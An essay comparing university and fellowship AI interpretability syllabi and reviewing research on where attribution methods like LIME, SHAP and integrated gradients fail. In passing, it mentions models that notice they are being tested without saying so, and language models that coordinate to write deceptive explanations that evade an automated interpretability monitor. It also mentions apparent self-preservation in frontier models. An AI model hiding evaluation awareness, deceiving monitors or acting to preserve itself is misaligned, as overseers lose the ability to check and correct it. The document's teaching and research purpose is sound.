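If the five topics receive equal time, interpretability gets six hours. Participants need to know roughly how developers train language models, and BlueDot considers its own two-hour introduction enough preparation. Many participants could follow the idea of LIME, but teaching integrated gradients properly would require calculus, which isn't a prerequisite. An hour on LIME and SHAP would also take a sixth of the interpretability time. These constraints are enough to explain why the published topics don't include either method.

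MAIA, a student group at MIT, covers interpretability and evaluations together in one week of its course. In *Week 6*, students must be able to describe at a high level what researchers can discover with attribution graphs, probes and natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. They must also be able to name at least one concrete finding about a frontier model, such as that it noticed it was being tested without saying so. They do not have to use any of the methods.

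MAIA's students do encounter criticism of interpretability. They have to give the strongest case for and against relying on it to detect deceptive AI, and they read an argument by Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, that it will never do this reliably. A recommended essay argues against almost every proposed way interpretability could reduce risk. But this criticism concerns what interpretability can achieve for safety. Finding the flaw in a particular explanation is a different skill, and students who only read about methods get little practice in it. The recommended and further readings all date from 2022 or later, so students do not encounter the earlier disputes about explanations there.

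Students in Harvard's first course on AI safety had a much stronger background. Barak (2025), in *CS 2881R*, required proofs, probability, information theory and an undergraduate machine learning course, and expected students to be able to train a basic neural network. Anyone who met these requirements could learn the classical methods quickly. Yet only one of the thirteen lectures covered interpretability, in a session of under three hours with guest speakers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its listed topics were activations, sparse autoencoders, black-box models and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering). The rest of the term covered subjects such as security, content policy, economic effects and military uses.

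Students in Barak's course learned to doubt published results mainly by repeating them. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg, describes the assignments. To get in, applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. For the midterm, the roughly 70 students recreated one of five papers, then changed something, such as the model, the dataset or the prompts, to see whether the result survived. Rinberg thinks universities are well placed to do this kind of checking, because many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked".

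Replicating published results is a serious alternative to teaching attribution first. A student who sees a result fail on a second model learns to distrust a method's first success, and does so using the models that safety researchers study. Replication is less reliable for teaching students about explanations, because many of the papers people replicate do not offer any, and students learn a different lesson when a result holds up than when it fails.

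Some of the Harvard students wanted more technical material. Twenty-one of the 69 answered an anonymous questionnaire. Rinberg's ChatGPT summary of their answers includes suggestions for broader coverage of interpretability, but no requests for a particular method.

### Fifteen weeks at Berkeley

At the University of California, Berkeley, Fithian (2026) sets out fifteen weeks of readings for a graduate group in *AI Interpretability*, and no week is devoted to LIME, SHAP or saliency maps. A shortage of time cannot explain the omission, because the schedule includes neuroscience and machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Bau Lab's course at Northeastern University is also mainly mechanistic, but it devotes a week to attribution.

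The Berkeley group spends its first four weeks on what interpretability is for, including essays in which Nanda questions the field's most ambitious goals. The next nine weeks cover methods, starting with activation patching, then steering, and later extracting knowledge from a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders come only in week 12, followed by a study that traces a frontier model's behaviour through features and circuits. The last two weeks cover deceptive models and the limits of interpretability.

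Several readings would teach students to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which is what an explainable-AI lecturer hopes they will learn from the failures of SHAP. Week 10, for example, covers causal scrubbing, a way to test a claim about how a network performs a task. Researchers first write down which parts of the computation should matter if the claim is true. They then replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the claim implies that this should make no difference. If the model's behaviour changes, the claim was wrong or incomplete. The test requires no knowledge of attribution.

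In week 15 of the Berkeley course, students read about language models that coordinate to write deceptive explanations and so evade an automated interpretability system. The corresponding reading in Harvard's explainable-AI course covers attacks on LIME and SHAP. Both readings show that a model can behave badly while its explanation looks harmless, but Berkeley's is much closer to the situation that safety researchers worry about.

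Berkeley's students therefore learn about tests of faithfulness and deceptive explanations without studying the classical methods, but only after weeks of reading about methods that appear to work. Harvard's explainable-AI course covers the failures much sooner. Fithian calls the Berkeley schedule tentative and doesn't say why it omits attribution, so it is unclear whether the omission was deliberate.

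### Nanda's case for learning the basics quickly

Nanda argues for a short introduction in more detail than these courses do. In advice for beginners last updated in September 2025, he recommends three stages. The first takes at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Beginners write a small transformer, learn to use the software, and practise four essential techniques until they can code them on a small model: activation patching, probing, using sparse autoencoders, and inspecting the texts that most strongly activate a component. In the second stage, they spend two to four weeks on throwaway research projects of one to five days each. In the third, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project after its sprint unless it looks promising.

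He gives several reasons for moving on so quickly. Mechanistic interpretability is an empirical science, and running experiments gives beginners the context to understand what they read. Working on a project also shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter, and they can go back and fill those. He warns that people with an academic background often spend months reading papers before they write any code. Beginners also find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, but need months to find out whether a research idea was good, so it makes sense to practise the skills with faster feedback first.

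These are good arguments against a long preparatory course, such as a term of explainable AI, but weaker ones against a short unit. An afternoon spent running the randomization test on a saliency map would be hands-on and give feedback in minutes, so it might be a good exercise by Nanda's own criteria. The argument for brevity doesn't determine whether it should come before a similar exercise with probes.

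He never mentions LIME, SHAP or saliency maps in his advice, and his views on older work in general are mixed. He thinks earlier papers contain accumulated wisdom along with a good deal of nonsense, and that many are misleading or false. But he tells beginners to search the literature before starting a project, because researchers in the field often repeat earlier work. He finds it "kind of embarrassing" that linear probes, which he calls a decade-old technique, have turned out to be so useful for monitoring AI systems. The survey he recommends as a reference begins its account of methods with input attribution, although he advises against reading all of it.

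He also recommends methods that don't look inside the model. He thinks beginners should learn to vary prompts carefully and read a model's written reasoning, and should use these simple methods first when they work. They were enough in one project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in frontier models. So he can't be leaving out LIME on the principle that only internal methods count. More likely, he leaves it out because a researcher with a language model can change the prompt directly and read the answer, and often learns more from that than from a score for each word.

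Nanda argues openly against some lines of research. He no longer recommends new work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including the kind he once did himself, and he regards small improvements to sparse autoencoders as the end of a fad. ARENA still offers exercises on a toy model that does modular arithmetic, and an exhausted research topic can make an excellent exercise. The same could be true of saliency maps, so the fact that researchers have moved on from a method is a poor reason by itself to drop it from a course.

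These sources therefore give weaker reasons for omitting the classical methods than the uniformity of the syllabi suggests. Nanda defends a short list of basics without discussing the classical methods. BlueDot, MAIA, Barak and Fithian list what they teach without explaining what they leave out, as is normal for a syllabus. Five similar syllabi are also weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be, because several of the courses have ties to Nanda. He was a guest lecturer at Harvard, his essays are on the reading lists at MIT and Berkeley, he has spoken at ARENA, and he recommends ARENA's exercises to beginners.

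### What fellowships look for in applicants

Many learners take these courses to get into a research fellowship, so the fellowships' selection criteria influence what they study. BlueDot designed its course to make participants strong candidates for programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. MATS places people with an experienced researcher for several months, during which they usually write a paper.

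Nanda supervises a group at MATS that accepts both complete newcomers to interpretability and people with more than a year of experience. He says the newcomers often publish at a leading conference within a few months. Applicants therefore do not need long experience in interpretability, let alone a background in explainable AI. He advises anyone looking for a mentor to have some public research, because it is hard to fake. An applicant with a free month would benefit more from doing a small project than from surveying attribution methods.

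ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, which began with 27 participants. It selects people through an application form, a coding test and an interview. It looks for commitment to AI safety and technical ability, especially in Python, so knowledge of SHAP would make little difference to an application.

For jobs in interpretability, Nanda lists a record of completed research, a grasp of the field's main ideas and literature, engineering skill, productivity, and scepticism about one's own and other people's results. Candidates could learn scepticism from the history of saliency maps. They could also learn it by trying to break a probe, which would also give them a language-model project for their application, so a learner who has to choose between the two has more incentive to work on the probe.

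### A safety course that includes saliency maps

*Introduction to ML Safety* is an exception. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, announced the course in 2022. Dan Hendrycks, its main author, wrote it for people who already knew machine learning but were not necessarily worried about existential risk. He designed it to resemble an ordinary university course, with lectures, readings and assignments.

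One of the course's seven sections, on monitoring, has a lecture on transparency alongside lectures on anomaly detection and Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. The transparency lecture covers saliency maps for images and their equivalent for text, including the caveat that these maps are sometimes not very useful. Students then move on to feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an image that activates one component of a network as strongly as possible.

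This approach covers the classical methods in part of one lecture, where students hear what a saliency map is and why they should be careful with it. It resembles the proposal to teach only attribution's failures, but with less practice. The programming assignments in the monitoring section concern anomalies and Trojans, though a later assignment asks students to use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethical judgments. When the course appeared, its makers described it as a beta version, tested it on students in a summer programme and invited universities to run it. It predates the work on sparse autoencoders that fills much of the newer syllabi, and in 2022 there were fewer mechanistic methods to teach instead of saliency maps.

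## Courses that teach both, and what attribution costs in time

Seven recent or forthcoming courses cover, or at least touch on, both families of methods. Three begin with explainable AI and reach mechanistic interpretability later. The other four are mainly about the insides of networks and spend from about ten minutes to four meetings on attribution. None of the seven tests one order against another, but their schedules allow a rough estimate of how much class time attribution takes.

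### Explainable AI first, mechanistic interpretability later

The University of Cambridge's *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* is a 16-hour master's module that will next run in early 2027 for at most 20 students. Input attribution is the second of its nine topics and mechanistic interpretability is the seventh. The topics between them are methods that trace a prediction to training examples, models that people can read directly, networks that reason through human concepts, and systems that combine networks with symbolic logic. The last two topics are language models and applications to AI safety.

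In Cambridge's module description for 2025–26, the teachers gave the field two tasks, explaining a network's predictions and designing networks that people can interpret. For 2026–27 they have added a third, reverse-engineering what a trained network computes, and they now call explainability and interpretability central pillars of AI safety. Students will have to apply activation patching and steering, and the reading list marks ARENA's exercises as highly recommended. But students will still learn to use LIME and SHAP first. The teachers don't say why they kept this order, and they may have done so as much from habit as from conviction.

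In Cambridge's 2025–26 course, attribution took one of ten lectures and the first of three practicals, while mechanistic interpretability took two lectures and the last practical. A project that reimplemented and extended a published paper counted for 70% of the mark. Of the 24 papers on offer, five were on mechanistic interpretability and three on saliency. A student could therefore learn attribution early and still do most of the assessed work on circuits or sparse autoencoders.

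Lesia Semenova's CS 671 at Rutgers University, *Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2026), met for three hours every Monday for 14 weeks. Students presented papers on interpretable models in weeks 4 and 5, on LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients in week 6, and on the pitfalls of these methods in week 7. The schedule for week 7 also lists a guest lecture on attribution failures by Suraj Srinivas, who co-taught Harvard's 2023 course, which had the same sequence. Mechanistic interpretability began in week 9.

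Semenova's stated aim is to develop judgment, and one of the course's guiding questions is what SHAP and LIME guarantee. Later sessions compare mechanistic interpretability with post-hoc explanation and discuss the limits of current approaches to language models. Students who have just spent three hours on the failures of attribution have a good chance of asking similar questions about circuits, though a syllabus can't show whether they did. This is about as favourable a version of teaching classical methods first as one could design.

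*The Inner Workings of AI* (Samek, 2026) sets out a four-hour online course for the HCI International conference that follows the same order. The course starts with classical explainable AI and the misconceptions of early research, then covers circuits and features, alignment and control, and finally applications. Samek uses the classical methods to expose "Clever Hans" effects, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The newsgroup classifier that recognised atheism by the word "Posting" is one case. Such cases may be the best reason to start with attribution, because they show beginners that a model can be right for a bad reason, and so why anyone would want to look inside it.

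Boston University's CS 599, a research seminar from autumn 2025, focused on mechanistic interpretability but taught classical methods first. After two introductory meetings, students spent four on saliency maps, GradCAM (a related method for images), integrated gradients and SHAP, with LIME as recommended reading. By the eighth meeting they were studying the causal role of a language model's components. A course can evidently start with classical methods without delaying the study of model internals by half a term.

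### Attribution as one topic among many

Stanford (2026) offered CS 221M, a course on mechanistic interpretability, for the first time in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications. Attribution shared one meeting in the second week with behavioural testing. Attribution probably got much less of the time, since it fills only the last six of the 45 slides in Huang (2026), *Behavioral Analysis and Input Attribution*. Huang multiplies each input by its gradient, shows that the resulting score can be zero for an input that matters, and introduces integrated gradients to fix this. The slides do not mention LIME or SHAP.

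Most of the session concerned minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one feature. A model may correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". If it gives the same verdict for "The judge paid the actor", it is probably just matching words. Huang separates background features, which should not affect the answer, from causal features, which should change it predictably. In a demonstration, the class designed variants of an algebra question to test whether a language model had worked out the answer or memorised it.

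One of the main arguments for teaching LIME first is that it gives beginners a simple setting in which to practise perturbing inputs. Minimal pairs offer the same practice on a language model, and students have to predict the result before they see it. Students also don't have to fit a linear model or choose a width σ. But they don't practise removing several features at once, as LIME does, and this matters when two features carry the same information.

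*Actionable Interpretability*, one of two relevant courses Northeastern University ran in spring 2026, had no session on attribution methods. After six weeks on probes, patching, sparse autoencoders and circuits, students read *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), which introduced the randomization test. It was one of two papers assigned for a meeting on "cautionary results". Of the seven courses, this one comes closest to teaching only attribution's failures. In January, the students had already seen random weights used to check a mechanistic tool, when they read a paper about interpreting randomly initialised transformers with sparse autoencoders.

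The other course, *Neural Mechanics*, put students from different disciplines into teams to study how language models represent a concept from outside computer science. In the schedule from Northeastern University (2026), attribution comes in week 7, after patching and probes but before circuits. The teachers seem to have moved it earlier, because the written unit refers to circuits as already familiar to students, and a table in Bau Lab's *Week 0* places attribution in weeks 9 to 11. David Bau gave a reason at the end of Sarti's guest lecture, *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*. Many teams were studying how models process complex natural text, and he thought attribution suited that work well enough to cover it before the spring break.

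### The Neural Mechanics unit

The written unit covers about a dozen methods in three groups. The first uses gradients and includes saliency, integrated gradients, and a variant of integrated gradients whose path stays close to the representations of real words. The second perturbs the input and includes LIME, SHAP, plain ablation (removing one word at a time and recording the fall in the output), and a method that swaps each word for a plausible alternative so as not to leave an unnatural gap. The third traces attention weights through successive layers. These weights govern how much a transformer draws on each earlier word.

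Bau Lab advises students to prefer gradient methods to LIME and SHAP for transformers. It says that LIME and SHAP assume additivity, meaning that each word contributes separately, whereas transformers cannot represent additive models. I find this reasoning weak because Shapley values can be computed for models that are not additive, and integrated gradients also divide an output into scores that add up. Shapley values and integrated gradients were exactly the same on the AND and OR models, which are not additive.

 

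In the sceptical half of the unit, students must complete a list of mandatory checks before trusting an attribution:

- Compare the scores with those from a model with random weights, and from one trained on random labels.
- Remove the high-scoring words and confirm that this does more damage than removing random ones.
- Compare at least two or three methods, and investigate any disagreement.
- Confirm that the scores beat simple alternatives, such as ranking words by frequency.
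- For integrated gradients, confirm that the scores add up as they should (completeness).

Each team then applies attribution to its own concept and hands in heatmaps for 10 to 15 examples, the results of the checks, the correlation between scores and ablation effects, and cases where the two don't match. The Edinburgh project had no such stated requirement.

An hour-long exercise on puns prepares students for this. They spend the first 15 minutes setting up the analysis and choosing ten puns that the model clearly recognises, according to a probe they trained earlier. For the next 25 minutes they use three methods to score how much each word raises the probe's output, then compare the rankings to see whether the punchline or the words that set it up score higher. In the last 20 minutes they remove the three highest-scoring words, then some low-scoring ones, and plot each word's score against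 the effect of removing it.

The exercise is short and concrete, and it makes students test a picture they might otherwise have accepted without question. But it explains only the probe's output. To learn which words affect the model's own behaviour, students would have to apply attribution to something the model does, such as its next-word prediction.

The lecture differed a good deal from the written unit. Sarti spoke for most of the 88-minute lecture on 24 February and mentioned neither LIME nor the randomization test. The class was scheduled for 100 minutes, which was too short to also fit the hour-long exercise on puns, so students must have done it at another time or skipped it.

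They mostly heard advice on using attribution well. In one example, a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient scores give the most weight to "from" and almost none to "dog". This is reasonable, because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. If the student instead attributes the difference between the probabilities of "barking" and "crying", "dog" becomes important and "from" hardly matters.

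In another example, Sarti asked an old model whether 3 plus 3 equals 6. It answered yes, but the numbers received little of the attribution. He suspected that the model was ignoring the sum, so he asked whether 3 plus 3 equals 7, and it answered yes again. He told the class that the scores had proved nothing, but they had suggested a one-line test. I think this is a better example for future researchers than most of the syllabi offer, because Sarti used the scores as a reason to run an experiment and relied on the experiment for his conclusion. The example also took a few minutes to teach.

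### Errors in the sceptical half

The sceptical half relies on summaries of published tests, and two of these summaries differ from the papers.

Bau Lab reports that simple gradients and integrated gradients pass the randomization test, while two relatives of the saliency map, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, fail. Adebayo and colleagues list only gradients and GradCAM as passing. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomizing the weights scrambled the signs of the scores, so pixels that had counted for a class could now count against it. But largely the same pixels stood out, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

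The sample code has a related problem. It computes attributions for a trained and a random model and raises an error only if the two sets of numbers are almost identical. Practically any method that uses the weights will pass, including one whose two maps look the same to a person. According to the comment beside the code, the difference should be substantial, but the code doesn't measure how large it is. Adebayo and colleagues measured it with rank correlations and image similarity metrics.

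The other summary is of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. According to Bau Lab, accuracy stays at about 64% even after 90% of pixels "chosen by importance" are removed. In the paper, that figure (63.53%, against 76.68% on intact images) is for the control condition, where pixels were removed at random, and it shows how much of a photograph is redundant. Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random did.

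Bau Lab says correctly that many popular methods did no better than chance, but doesn't mention that integrated gradients was one of them. Both discrepancies make the method that the unit recommends for reliable attribution look better than it did in the papers. The papers tested image classifiers, and integrated gradients may behave better on text, but students would need to know about the problem to check. They could guard against such discrepancies fairly quickly by reading the papers themselves, as students of *Actionable Interpretability* did with the first.

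### Is ablation the "ground truth"?

Bau Lab repeatedly calls ablation "ground truth" and tells students that attribution may be unfaithful if it correlates poorly with the effect of removing each word. But in the OR model, removing either input alone changes nothing, so treating ablation as ground truth would imply that neither input matters, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

A third input turns this into a small version of the pun exercise. Suppose that either of two words is enough to give a pun away, that a third word adds a weak hint, and that the probe's score is

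f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂ + 0.2 · x₃

with every word present (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fall in score when only this word is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Score when only this word remains | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the first two rows is −1, the worst possible, so a student following the instructions would conclude that integrated gradients had failed. But the exercise also asks students to remove the top-scoring words together. Removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the score by 1, while removing x₃ lowers it by only 0.2, so integrated gradients succeed on this test. The two halves of the 20-minute task lead to opposite conclusions because removing words one at a time cannot reveal when one word is a backup for another.

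Sarti's lecture gave students what they needed to sort this out. He warned that when a text mentions something more than once, the model can rely on another mention if a researcher removes one, so a word's high score doesn't mean that removing it would change the prediction. He also presented two tests of faithfulness. One removes the important words to see whether the prediction collapses, and the other keeps only those words to see whether it survives. The last row of the table applies the second test to single words, and its results correlate perfectly with integrated gradients. The two tests check necessity and sufficiency, the same distinction that separates noising from denoising in activation patching.

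Hooker and colleagues write that for feature importance "there is no ground truth", since anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. They also point out that a damaged input is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may fall because the input is strange and not because useful information is gone. In their experiments, basic attribution methods seemed to work when the network was not retrained and did worse than chance when it was. They acknowledge that retraining also has a drawback, because the researcher then tests a different model from the one the scores describe.

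Students should still run ablation as a check, because it measures something definite. But it would be safer to teach it as one more measurement with its own blind spot, as the unit does with every other method.

### The cost in hours

The table below estimates how much class time each course gives to input attribution, including its pitfalls. Harvard's 2023 course is there for comparison.

| Course | Where attribution comes | Hours on attribution | Share of class time |
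|---|---|---|---|
| Samek's conference course | First of four parts | about 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Cambridge, L193 | Lecture 2 of 10, practical 1 of 3 | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| Harvard, 2023 | Weeks 4 and 5 of 13 | about 5 of 33 | 15% |
| Boston University, CS 599 | Meetings 3 to 6 of 26 | about 5 of 33 | 15% |
| Rutgers, CS 671 | Weeks 6 and 7 of 14 | 6 of 42 | 14% |
| Northeastern, *Neural Mechanics* | One meeting of 28, in week 7 | 1.7 of 47 | 4% |
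| Northeastern, *Actionable Interpretability* | Half of one meeting of 24 | 0.8 of 40 | 2% |
| Stanford, CS 221M | Part of one meeting of 19, in week 2 | 0.2 to 0.7 of 25 | 1–3% |

The estimates rest on several assumptions:

- Only scheduled class time counts. Reading, homework and projects would raise most of the figures, and Cambridge expects students to finish about a third of each practical at home.
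- Cambridge will divide its hours in 2027 as it did in 2025–26.
- Samek's four parts are equally long, with no breaks.
- Harvard's class met for two and a half hours a week, and each meeting at Boston University lasted 75 minutes. These are guesses.
- Stanford's lower figure assumes that every slide took equally long, and the upper one that attribution filled half the meeting. Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* gives the length of a meeting as 80 minutes.
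- Methods that trace predictions to training data do not count, except where CS 671 combines them with input attribution in week 6.

Courses that treat attribution as a main topic spend three to six hours on it, except for Samek's, which is very short. Mechanistic courses that treat it as a side topic spend less than two hours on it.

The same time would allow a modest amount of mechanistic work. The 1.7 hours in *Neural Mechanics* equal one more meeting like the one in week 5, which covered activation patching and related ways of locating facts and functions in a network. Cambridge could replace its three hours with another mechanistic lecture and a second practical. The six hours in CS 671 equal four and a half Stanford meetings, enough to cover probes, an introduction to causal methods, steering and causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given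 component. A newer ARENA exercise set takes one or two days, so those six hours, the longest attribution block in the table, would cover one set at most.

Teaching attribution displaces more material in a short programme than in a long one. In a 40-hour course, a lecture on attribution displaces very little. ARENA has fewer than five days for interpretability, so a six-hour block would take about a fifth of that time, and participants would lose probes or steering. An example like Sarti's arithmetic one would fit into either course.

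Attribution also accounts for only a small part of the wait in the classical-first courses. Students of CS 671 had 24 hours of class before their first session on mechanistic interpretability, and only six of those hours covered attribution and its failures. At Cambridge, attribution took three of the ten hours before that point. Interpretable models, concept-based networks, counterfactuals and project planning took up much of the rest. A safety student who takes an existing explainable-AI course therefore spends much of the time on topics other than LIME and SHAP. A new course could, like Boston University's, teach attribution first and reach model internals within a month.

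What students gain from these hours is unknown. Northeastern University invited students taking *Neural Mechanics* to join an optional study of the course's learning outcomes, but no results appear to be public. Even good results would not be evidence that attribution belongs in week 7, for the same reason that the Edinburgh ratings are not evidence about teaching order.

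## Tests and proofs that exposed the limits of attribution

The best argument for spending class time on attribution is the research that showed where it fails. Each result below could fill a class, and students would learn from each a habit that also helps when studying a language model's internals.

### Randomizing a model's weights

An edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture. It uses no trained model or training data, so it cannot explain why a model called something a bird. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like the maps from several popular saliency methods. Someone who judged those maps by eye might therefore have accepted the edge detector's output as an explanation of the model.

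"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model. The first randomizes the network's weights cumulatively, from the output layer towards the input, and computes a new map at every step. It is also run with only one layer randomized at a time. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until its outputs match the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. This network has memorized noise and does no better than guessing on new images. If a network were retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanation of a scan stayed the same, that explanation could not have explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

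Plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

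With integrated gradients, as described earlier, the signs of the scores changed but the outline of a bird survived. The outline survived because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and the bright shapes in the photograph reappear in the map.

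Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can distort the first test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. A map that highlights the digit would then be correct for both networks, and the similarity between the two maps could not be used to judge the saliency method.

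To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps from random and trained weights should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects with random weights, but only the espresso with trained weights. It also passed the test on digits with extra shapes added, and on a task where the network had to tell whether half of a digit was missing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the method's earlier failure may come from the tasks, and that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

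This criticism weakens the ranking more than the idea behind the test, which Yona and Greenfeld accept. On ordinary images, Guided Backpropagation still produced nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, so an analyst could not have told the two networks apart from the map alone. Yona and Greenfeld's own evidence also consists largely of example maps that the reader compares by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

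Researchers can also read too much into a passed randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the saliency maps of its image classifier, which was designed to be interpretable, change a great deal when the weights are randomized. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a method that converted the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because the speckle would change with the weights. The test can catch a map that doesn't depend on the model, but passing it doesn't show that the map describes the model correctly.

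Students should learn to check what an explanation looks like when there is nothing to explain. They can do this by running the method on a random model, using a task where the answer should change, and testing further if it does. Researchers have since used the same control on sparse autoencoders.

### Removing pixels and retraining

An attribution map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain benchmark, often called ROAR, tests for this. They ranked the pixels in every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They trained five networks per condition on each of three datasets: ImageNet (photographs of everyday objects and animals), Birdsnap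 (birds) and Food 101 (dishes).

Removing 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images at random cut accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the altered images looking unlike the ones the model was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues showed the same problem using artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed features in the order of the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Performance fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

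The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. Lower figures mean a better ranking.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 66.65% |
| At random | 63.53% | 38.12% |
| By an edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% |
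| Gradient, with SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% |
| Gradient, with VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% |

All three basic methods did worse here than both random choice and an edge detector, except that Guided Backpropagation slightly beat random choice when only 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, didn't help. On Birdsnap, a new network trained without the 90% of pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, so those pixels were of almost no use to it. But squaring each map before averaging produced one of the best rankings in the study. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the 15 maps, did about as well. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the improvement, though they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

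Later work suggests that the benchmark is partly responsible for these extremes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use information in the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes pixels along the outline of a bird, the gap is shaped like a bird. Random gaps carry no such information, which may be one reason random removal did more damage.

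Smooth maps also seem to have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on small photographs. With integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. GradCAM and three other methods did find important pixels. Two of these four did slightly better than the others, but blurring the map of one of the weaker methods let it catch up. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the benchmark.

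The version of that paper prepared for a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability calls attribution methods "foundational building blocks" of the field. It aims to fix how researchers test attribution, on the assumption that they will keep using it. The results so far support criticism of some attribution methods, but not of attribution as a whole. On image classifiers, some widely taught methods did worse than chance and some less familiar ones did much better, though nobody can be sure how much of the gap is due to the test.

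For any later experiment, students can learn from this to compare a method with a control that uses no information about the model, and then to look for ways a method could score well on the test without explaining the model correctly.

### Methods that disagree

People often run several methods on the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how well the results match. It compared LIME, the general version of SHAP, and four gradient methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The four datasets covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

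They used six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only shared features in the same position. Other measures compare the signs of the scores or the order of all the features.

- For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. What one method placed near the top, the other tended to place near the bottom.
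- For news articles, rank agreement on the 11 most important words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On average, the two methods put about one word or none in the same position.
- For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

Disagreement was generally worse with more features, and at least as bad for a neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanations of a complicated model may be wrong in different ways. This is plausible, but correct explanations can also disagree, as they did on the AND and OR models. They can disagree even when the model is linear. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients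 and Shapley values both give 3 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first.

Raising x₁ by one changes the output more than raising x₂ by one, but setting x₂ to zero changes it more than setting x₁ to zero. This difference probably explains why, in the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Only the methods in the second pair multiply gradients by the input or by its distance from a baseline.

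Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but it would also remove a warning that an explanation may be wrong. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that they are right if a developer has trained the model to produce it. Even without such training, LIME and SHAP could agree because both query the model on similar altered inputs. People can also build biased models whose bias both methods miss.

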